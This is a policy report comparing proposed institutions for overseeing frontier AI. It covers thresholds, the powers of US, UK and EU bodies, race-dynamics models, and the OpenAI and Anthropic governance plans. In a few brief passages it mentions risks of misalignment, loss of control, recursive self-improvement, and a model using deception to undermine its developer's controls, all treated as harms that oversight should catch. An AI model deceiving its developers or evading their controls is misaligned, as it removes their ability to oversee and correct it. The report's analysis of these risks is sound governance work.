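# New institutions to govern advanced AI: how proposals from AI companies compare with those of academics and civil society

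## What is frontier AI, and what kinds of institution could oversee it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft a contract, whereas most earlier AI systems did a single job. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build frontier models, and in 2026 the head of each company published a plan for a new body to oversee them. The Axios article *Behind the Curtain* compared Dario Amodei's plan to the US aviation authority, Demis Hassabis's to the self-regulator of US securities brokers, and Sam Altman's to the international nuclear agency. Economists, academics, unions, consumer groups and civil-rights groups have proposals too, often for quite different institutions.

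The US government has largely stopped using the term "AI". In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead. As Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order gives the new term the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. That definition includes both frontier models and programs that sort job applications. Technology companies use "superintelligence", one word, much more narrowly, to mean a still hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities.

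### Where the frontier begins

An institution for frontier AI needs a rule for which models count. Lawmakers have tried three.

One way to define frontier AI is by the amount of computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of computer arithmetic. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers can estimate the figure before training begins, so legal duties can apply before the model exists. But training compute is only an indirect measure of ability. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold this year may be able to do everything that a model above it could do last year.

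The boundary could also depend on the developer's size. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares university laboratories and small start-ups. But a young company with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a very dangerous model and stay below the threshold.

The remaining approach is to test what a model can do. US Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, created a classified benchmark for skill at cyberattacks and the label "covered frontier model" for any model that reaches a classified score. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release the model to selected "trusted partners". This approach comes closest to measuring what people worry about, but the result depends on who writes and marks the test, and under the order no outside expert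 is in a position to catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the order contains no public definition of a covered model, and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

### Scope, mandate and accountability

The boundary of frontier AI partly determines an institution's scope, meaning which developers, AI systems and risks it covers. Scope is also territorial. In the United States, a federal law can displace state laws on the same subject (preemption), so a narrow federal scheme could replace broader state protections.

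An institution's mandate is what it may do, from giving advice to blocking a model's release or halting training. Its accountability depends on who appoints, funds, audits and can overrule it, and who can challenge its decisions. Accountability matters more when the mandate is larger. For example, an institution that only publishes research doesn't need an appeals process.

### The institutional forms

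An advisory research institute has the smallest mandate. It tests, studies and publishes, and others decide whether to act. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, for example, recommends limits on workers' exposure to dust or chemicals, but these bind employers only if a separate regulator turns them into a rule.

A standards body writes down an agreed way of doing something, such as running a test or wiring a house. It cannot make anyone comply, but others can make its standards binding. For example, the National Fire Protection Association, a private American non-profit, writes the National Electrical Code, which states and cities then adopt as law.

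Under a licensing system, an activity is forbidden until an authority approves it. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trial evidence and approved the drug, so both delay and doubt keep it off the market. Many strong safety regulators do not license. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) offered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as a comparison for AI. That agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards, but carmakers certify their own new models, and the agency relies mainly on recalls after the cars are on the road. Recalls work tolerably well for cars because owners can bring them back.

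A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, usually funded by the firms it regulates, that makes and enforces rules under government supervision. The standard example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities brokers. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can inspect, fine and expel them, and because expulsion ends most of a broker's business, they have little choice but to comply. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A long-standing worry about self-regulatory organisations is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense, though this can happen to government agencies too. According to Axios, critics of the three company plans fear that complicated certification would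 suit firms that already employ the necessary lawyers and security teams, and burden start-ups and open-source developers.

Governments can also license private auditors and require each developer to hire one, with the auditors competing for the work. An audit is an outside check of whether a developer's practices and claims meet a stated standard. Third-party evaluation is narrower and covers only the testing of a model by an organisation other than its developer. The EU relies on a similar market of private auditors for riskier medical devices. Manufacturers choose and pay a private "notified body", approved by a national authority, and cannot sell a device without its certificate. The weakness of this arrangement is that auditors depend for their income on the firms they examine.

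AI companies already use outside testers voluntarily. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding this work, amid doubts about the state of the science and the testers' independence. The Federation of American Scientists suggests assigning the testing to research centres that the US government already funds. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' fees.

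An international agency gets its powers from treaties, so it can compel states only as far as they have agreed. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check nuclear material in countries that have accepted its safeguards. If a country cheats, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, but it has no police force and cannot impose fines.

Actual proposals mix these forms. A licensing agency might rely on private auditors for testing, or a self-regulatory organisation might begin with voluntary standards and later gain the power to keep a model off the market.

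### What the US, UK and EU bodies can do today

The US body has had three names. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

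The center kept its functions when it was last renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CAISSI also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors and is meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. None of these functions lets the center make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

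CAISI is also small and not very independent. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director, and two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers see this as political interference; others think that being closer to the president might bring the center money and influence.

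Its public output has shrunk as well. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described an instruction to stop publishing on what leading models can do. The halt cannot have been total at that point, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out six days after Hsiao's article. By November, however, ABC News reported that publication had stopped. The White House also did not release the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

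Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is better funded but has the same basic limitation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Companies still give it access voluntarily. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models.

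In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the institute "is not a regulator". It argued that voluntary cooperation does not ensure access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In October the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and require tests, as Smith (2026) described in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In its report, published on 18 November, the committee still counted the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British law.

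Only the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compel developers. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models date from 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The office may request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (WSGR Data Advisor 2026). Evaluation can include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

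The office does not license models, however, so a developer can put a general-purpose model on the market without its approval. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers when those fail. National authorities oversee most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

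### Four test systems

Proposals that sound alike can differ a great deal once there is a particular system to deal with. Four imaginary ones serve as test cases here:

1. The cyber model. A large US company is about to release it as a paid service, and it gives substantial help with cyberattacks.
2. The in-house model. Its developer has never released it and uses it inside the company to automate AI research. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company, with or without a public release.
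3. The foreign open-weight model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and modify. This one is highly capable, and its developer is based abroad.
4. The hiring tool. A small firm built it on a modest model to rank job applicants, and it discriminates against some of them.

Most existing arrangements are meant for cases like the cyber model. CAISI and the AI Security Institute could both test it before release if the company agreed, and the model might well cross the classified US threshold. Neither institute could stop the company from ignoring their findings and releasing it. The EU AI Office could order it off the European market, but probably only after it had gone on sale. The US government has other means of pressure, and Axios counted two occasions in the summer of 2026 when it improvised a restriction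 or delay on access to frontier models.

A model that a company uses only in-house is never released, so rules tied to release may not cover it. The US order asks for access in the days before a model first goes to trusted partners, which sets no date for a model that is never shared. The EU's rules apply mainly to models placed on the market, so it is uncertain how far they cover in-house models. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on internal deployment as a separate gap.

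Regulators can easily examine a foreign open-weight model but would struggle to control it after release. CAISSI can download and test such a model without permission. EU law applies wherever the developer has its headquarters, as The Next Web pointed out, so the AI Office could order a withdrawal and seek a fine. But copies already on private computers would keep working, so a recall of the kind car regulators use would achieve very little. For this reason, the British committee asked for stronger safeguards before any irreversible release.

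The hiring tool would fall outside all three boundaries. Its training took too little computation, its maker is too small, and it would show no hacking skill when tested. CAISSI's list of national-security risks does not mention discrimination, and the three company plans all focus on the small class of models that could cause catastrophic or strategic harm. In the EU, a national authority would handle the case, because the AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use regardless of the model's size. Of the four systems, this one is most like products that employers already use, and an institution that oversaw only frontier models would do little for a rejected applicant.

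## Why create a new institution instead of relying on existing ones?

Discrimination in hiring is already illegal in the United States, and a federal agency enforces that law, so the hiring tool calls for an enforcer who can examine software, but perhaps not for a new institution. The case for a new body mainly concerns the other three test systems and is roughly as follows. An AI company bears only part of the harm its models could do, and it loses ground to its rivals if it slows down to make them safer. Governments struggle to correct this because officials know less about the models than developers do, legislatures take years to act, and existing agencies each cover one sector and employ few AI specialists.

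### Harm to people outside the company

If a criminal uses the cyber model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the loss. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review of the research, gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer does not. Companies have the least reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

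The risk of being ruined by a catastrophe would not give AI companies enough reason to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that share a risk of disaster. When one of three labs speeds up, it raises the danger for all three but considers only its own share, about a third of the increase, and ignores what the rest of society would lose.

The main objection is that customers punish unsafe products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The agencies lose money when the chatbot errs, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The developer may still spend too little on safety, because it collects only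 part of the benefit. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. The objection is therefore fairly strong for the travel chatbot but weak for the cyber model, because most of the people the cyber model could harm are not the developer's customers.

### A race between two companies

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. Starting from this exchange, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled in *Racing to Ruin* why companies might fail to slow down even when they would all like to.

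A much simpler example shows the basic problem. Two companies each decide once whether to be cautious or go fast. The table gives one company's profit, say in billions of dollars.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is cautious | 3 | 0 |
| Company goes fast | 4 | 1 |

If its rival is cautious, a company gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being cautious. If its rival goes fast, it gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being cautious. Each company therefore does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both being cautious. Promises to be cautious don't help, because each company would gain by breaking its own.

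A penalty makes caution the better choice if the expected penalty exceeds 1, the amount a company gains by going fast in either column. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If inspectors detect every violation, any fine above 1 is enough. If they detect a quarter of violations, the fine must exceed 4, which is the most a company can earn. If they detect one in ten, it must exceed 10, which a company may be unable to pay. A legislature that sets large fines but hires no inspectors may therefore deter very little.

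Fines may not deter large AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that many firms have grown too large for ordinary penalties to hurt them. If the EU AI Office caught a quarter of violations and always fined a large developer the maximum 3 percent of worldwide turnover, the expected fine for each violation would be 0.75 percent of turnover. A company might willingly pay that for a few months' lead over its competitors. The office can also take a model off the market, which could be a stronger deterrent.

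Inspectors also have to check what the companies compete on. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by speeding up. A common limit on the share of computing power that labs devote to improving their models would lengthen the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses all human scientists from 18 months to 69. A lab that adopted the limit alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would only partly slow down. Gan takes several inputs, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a forecasting group's worked example, so the size of these effects is illustrative.

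There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe and moved one step, or chose Unsafe, moved a step and a half and earned more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. In an exploratory analysis, they found that players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. Such a game is a poor guide to how a company's board would behave, but the pattern is consistent with the premise.

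The best objection to the two-company example is that real companies choose repeatedly and can watch each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. When the risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can last. When the risk is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, and the firms can pace themselves without a regulator.

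To see why, suppose the shared danger cuts the profit for going fast alone in the table from 4 to 2. A company now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is cautious or goes fast, so it most needs reliable knowledge of what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, as with the in-house model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. So even on this more hopeful account, someone both companies trust has to look inside them, though that inspector might not need the power to punish.

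The example also leaves out a good deal:

- A fine reaches only companies under the regulator's jurisdiction. If a foreign rival goes fast, a domestic company that obeys the rule earns 0 and the rival earns 4.
- The benefits of caution are uncertain. If the dangers turn out to be small and faster progress would bring better medicines sooner, a fine that enforces caution could leave the public worse off.
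- Regulators make mistakes. Suppose inspectors catch a quarter of violators but also wrongly fine an eighth of cautious companies. Going fast now adds only an eighth to the chance of a fine, so the fine must exceed 8, and cautious companies lose more than 1 on average to mistaken penalties. If inspectors cannot tell caution from haste at all, no fine works.

### What officials know and how fast they can act

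Developers know far more about their models than governments do. According to the International AI Safety Report, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, and building a comparable model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders cannot easily build their own. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described the consequences of this gap when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both much better at cyberattacks than earlier models. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos.

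But officials' ignorance is also a reason to doubt their orders. *Policy on the AI Exponential* concedes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective, a point Amodei associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. An inspectorate would give regulators more of this information, but not all of it. A government that learns more also doesn't necessarily share what it learns. In June 2026, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

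Legislation is also slow. A major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, and its rules can go out of date in the meantime because AI capabilities improve from month to month. A threshold based on training compute, for example, misses improvements that come from giving a model more computing time when it answers. Amodei thinks that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. A standing body could revise its tests without waiting for a new law. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests updating them perhaps every quarter.

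But a new body takes time to build. The EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models about two years after the AI Act entered into force. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, thinks Congress is unprepared and proposes a bipartisan commission, like those that followed the Cold War and the September 11 attacks, to define solutions quickly. A commission might prevent a badly designed agency, but it would add another stage before anything became binding. Baird would take some steps immediately, such as requiring embedded independent reviewers.

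### Giving existing agencies more staff and powers

The Trump administration is the most important defender of existing agencies. In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* advised Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", favoring existing regulators with subject expertise and industry-led standards. An opinion article in The Hill similarly argues that the Federal Railroad Administration has an understanding of railways that a new AI agency would lack. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* adds that an agency responsible for every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator", replacing Congress and parts of dozens of other agencies.

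Existing regulatory powers cover many uses of AI. The AI Now Institute points out that the Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair or deceptive uses of AI, and that the Food and Drug Administration has issued guidance on AI in medical devices. Legislators who created a new agency would have to decide which of these responsibilities to move to it.

These are good arguments against one agency for all of AI, but weaker ones against a body that covers only frontier AI, because training a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector. A railway inspector can examine software that controls trains, but has no reason to visit a lab where an in-house model is automating AI research. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this gap its main criticism of the White House framework, which would also stop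 states from regulating frontier development and so leave no one overseeing it.

Existing agencies are also short of money and staff. The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, counting half of a two-year loan on top of its regular budget. It would need at least $84 million a year to do everything that the administration's own AI plan asks of it. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told a congressional hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. Other departments are losing staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said staff cuts had made human checks on AI unsustainable. The official was discussing the department's own use of AI, but a department without enough staff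 to check its own systems is unlikely to have enough to check other organisations' systems.

More money would not give CAISI the power to demand access to a model, though Congress could add that too. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the center, move it out of NIST and have it run transparency and audit rules, according to the Institute for Law & AI. After such changes, strengthening CAISI would differ from creating a new institution mostly in name. Political control would be a worry either way. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator that the White House controls.

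### Liability, insurance and transparency

Courts can make companies pay for harm without an agency having to predict it. People harmed by AI can already sue under ordinary law, and some experts cited in the International AI Safety Report expect liability to be central to protecting them. This weakens the first premise, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But a victim may be unable to trace the harm to a design decision, and the developer, the firm that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user may blame one another. Damages also come after the harm, and no company could pay for a true catastrophe.

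Insurance could help with payment, and an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to inspect. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, one anonymous participant suggested that AI developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Members would set minimum standards, police each other and collaborate on safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also recommends joint safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Either arrangement could start sooner than a government agency. But a company with a chance to pull ahead could leave, so membership would have to be compulsory or very valuable.

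Transparency rules demand less of everyone. They require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents, so that the public and researchers can judge for themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, asks policymakers for more reporting of this kind. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei's explanation was that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones. He now thinks that Mythos has shown the risks to be real and that disclosure is no longer enough. A company can publish an alarming test result and release the model anyway. In the two-company example, transparency makes detection more likely but doesn't add a penalty.

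### Waiting until the risks are better understood

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argued for restraint in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026), a January 2026 review of an earlier Amodei essay. He praised Amodei's call for evidence and for rules that impose the least burden necessary, but warned readers that Amodei has a large financial stake in the subject. He complained that legislators were ignoring Amodei's advice. Utah and Washington, for example, were considering requiring AI companions to remind users as often as every hour that they are using AI, with little evidence that this would work and some chance that people would learn to ignore all notices.

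Frazier recommends sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, and systematic collection of data on whether each law works. He would leave most existing applications, which he calls "Boring AI", largely free of new rules and reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". He also fears that compliance costs will favour large incumbents. Start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds like California's spare them these costs. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, also argues for light regulation, partly because anything heavier would have to survive a presidential veto.

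Frazier's standard and Amodei's newer position may be similar on cyberattacks. Frazier wrote before Mythos, which Amodei treats as the kind of proof that was missing. They could still disagree about biological weapons or loss of control over AI, where the worst outcomes have not happened and waiting for proof could mean waiting for a disaster. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma is more acute for the foreign open-weight model, whose release is irreversible, than for the cyber model, which its developer can withdraw if it proves more dangerous than expected.

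## Should a government body be able to block an AI model?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want the US government to require testing of the most capable AI models, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model that does badly. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would have a government evaluator examine each model and recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (10 June 2026) would give a government agency legal power to stop a deployment. In the accompanying essay, Amodei modelled this on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve a new aircraft design before it enters service.

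The plans otherwise have a lot in common. Both would require developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect their models' parameters from theft and refrain from punishing whistleblowers.

### Which developers and which risks

Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with no sales would have to comply if it trained a large enough model and spent $1.2 billion a year on AI research, but a university that trained an equally large model on a budget of $200 million would not.

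The spending test catches the well-funded start-ups that California's revenue threshold misses. The computing threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of California's. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI, worried in *AI #173* that people would react to the low computing threshold and overlook the financial condition, which does most to limit which developers are covered. Anthropic proposes that the agency review the criteria every year, and expects that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

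The evaluations OpenAI proposes would apply to "the most capable frontier models" and the audits to "large frontier developers", but OpenAI gives no numbers and leaves the thresholds for later. In June, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision markup of the plan, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI promises to avoid needless barriers for start-ups, but Khan pointed out that audits and evaluations would add costs for any start-up trying to reach the frontier. The size of that burden depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

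Anthropic names four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. OpenAI adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It gives special priority to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Both lists leave out privacy, fraud, discrimination and job losses. Khan called this narrowing the most consequential framing choice in OpenAI's paper. Khan considered it defensible because catastrophes are the worst outcomes, but also convenient for frontier developers because it shifts the burden from them to the government. Mowshowitz liked Anthropic's four but wanted a catch-all for dangers nobody has listed yet.

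### Who does the testing and what the public learns

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer would first test its own model. CAISI, the US testing center since renamed CAISSI, would then evaluate the model before public release, looking at what it can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. This duty would begin only once the center had enough staff and expertise. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer was following its own safety framework, and assessors certified by CAISI would make periodic technical reviews. The developer would publish its framework, its test reports, CAISI's findings and its response to those findings.

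Anthropic relies more on private evaluators. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start using at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would get the company's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and answers to reasonable questions. It would then publish a review and state whether it disagrees with the company's conclusions. A developer could still seek out the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, the government might rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, or pay them from a common industry fund. Ideally, Anthropic would like a government agency to be able to carry out the entire evaluation itself.

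The company would publish a risk report at least every six months. Whenever it released a significantly more capable model, it would also publish a system card describing the model's tests, abilities and limits. It would have 15 days to tell the government about a critical safety incident.

Khan criticized OpenAI's disclosure rules because a developer would write the framework, write the report and decide what to redact, while the annual auditor would not check whether the report was complete. Anthropic's evaluator would partly solve this, since it could read the unredacted version and comment publicly on the redactions. But OpenAI's plan is stricter on timing. It requires a government evaluation before release, whereas Anthropic's evaluator reviews the latest six-monthly risk report, on a schedule that need not match any release.

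### When the tests find a danger

OpenAI's plan would let CAISI only recommend safeguards for a model it concluded was dangerous. The developer could still release the model, provided it published the finding and explained its response. The developer could also release without penalty if CAISI missed its legal deadline for lack of staff or equipment. For example, if CAISI could evaluate two models a month and received five in the same week, each with a one-month deadline, three could reach the public without a government finding.

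Khan considers this deadline the central issue. The evaluation would constrain companies least when the evaluator was busiest, so Khan suggests that a missed deadline should trigger a limited extension instead. More money would help the evaluator mainly by letting it hire experts whom AI companies also want, since running tests takes far less computing power than training a model.

There is a serious case for an evaluator without a veto. OpenAI does not want a single gatekeeper, and Khan accepts that it is legitimate to want to keep a government censor from standing between a company and its product. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called OpenAI's plan reasonable and argued that a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified tests is less likely to turn into a licensing authority than the classified process in the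 June executive order. But nothing in the plan can stop a release. If a released model helped someone carry out a biological attack, publicity might embarrass the company and courts might later make it pay, but the harm would already be done.

Mowshowitz doubts that the lack of a veto would matter much in an emergency. He expects that if a test result were alarming enough, security officials would step in even without a specific power to do so, and the companies would go along. That is plausible, but it is also a reason to put the power in writing, because an improvised intervention has no fixed grounds and no obvious route of appeal.

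Anthropic does write it down. Its agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer did not complete and publish the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards.

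The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. It could not act on its own opinion of the risk. This protects companies from a hostile administration, but an agency with secret intelligence about a danger would have to wait for the company or its evaluator to report one.

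Anthropic offers several further protections for legislators to choose from. The agency might have to sue for each remedy, leaving the decision to a judge. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose a temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its remedies through a fast judicial review. OpenAI's plan has no appeals process. An appeals process is less necessary there because CAISI could not stop a release, but a company that thought a published CAISI finding was mistaken would have no formal way to contest it.

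Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how large the fines should be. Anthropic's proposed fines would rise with repeated violations and worldwide annual revenue, while OpenAI asks only for "enforceable consequences" and for courts to keep the power to impose liability for severe harms. Without specific amounts, nobody can tell whether a fine would exceed what a company gains by moving fast. Mowshowitz thinks even billion-dollar fines probably would not be enough by themselves.

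Anthropic's framework is also milder than the essay Amodei published with it, which says that the release of a model that fails high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". Mowshowitz took this to mean a licensing regime. The framework does not require approval before a release. It presents agency review as one option, suggests that legislators could start with a lighter approach, and reserves restrictions on existing models for extreme cases. The power it describes is closer to a recall, combined with a ban on the developer's next model, than to a licence.

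Days after Anthropic published the framework, the government blocked one of the company's models without such rules in place. It used export controls to take Fable 5 out of service, on 90 minutes' notice by Mowshowitz's account. The government treated the danger as imminent, but Mowshowitz argues that it wasn't. Anthropic's framework would let a court reverse a decision like this, but it does not define "imminent", and a company could lose days or weeks of business before a judge ruled.

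### What has yet to be built

Khan's main criticism is that the duties listed in OpenAI's plan have to be carried out in sequence, and the most important steps depend on things that do not exist. There are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and even tests for cyber and biological risks lack a common standard. There is also no pool of certified assessors. OpenAI asks CAISI to create all of this while also hiring staff, coordinating with other agencies and setting up secure computing facilities. New agencies often disappoint when they take on several unfamiliar jobs at once.

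OpenAI's paper also never defines "severe risk", a term on which several of its provisions depend, or "critical safety incident", which is another trigger. Khan cites a discouraging precedent, a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had no settled definition of an incident that they must report. Anthropic does better by listing four kinds of critical incident, including theft of a model's parameters and a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls.

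OpenAI would have CAISI develop its tests with AI companies, partly from measurements the companies supply. Some company involvement is unavoidable because most of the experts work at these companies. But whoever defines the measure of self-improvement largely decides what counts as dangerous, so Khan wants CAISI to keep the final say, publish its methods and have others validate them. Khan also questions the need for private assessors. They make sense when there are too many products for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers, and government staff could probably start sooner and stay more independent. Anthropic's plan has the same gap, and Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

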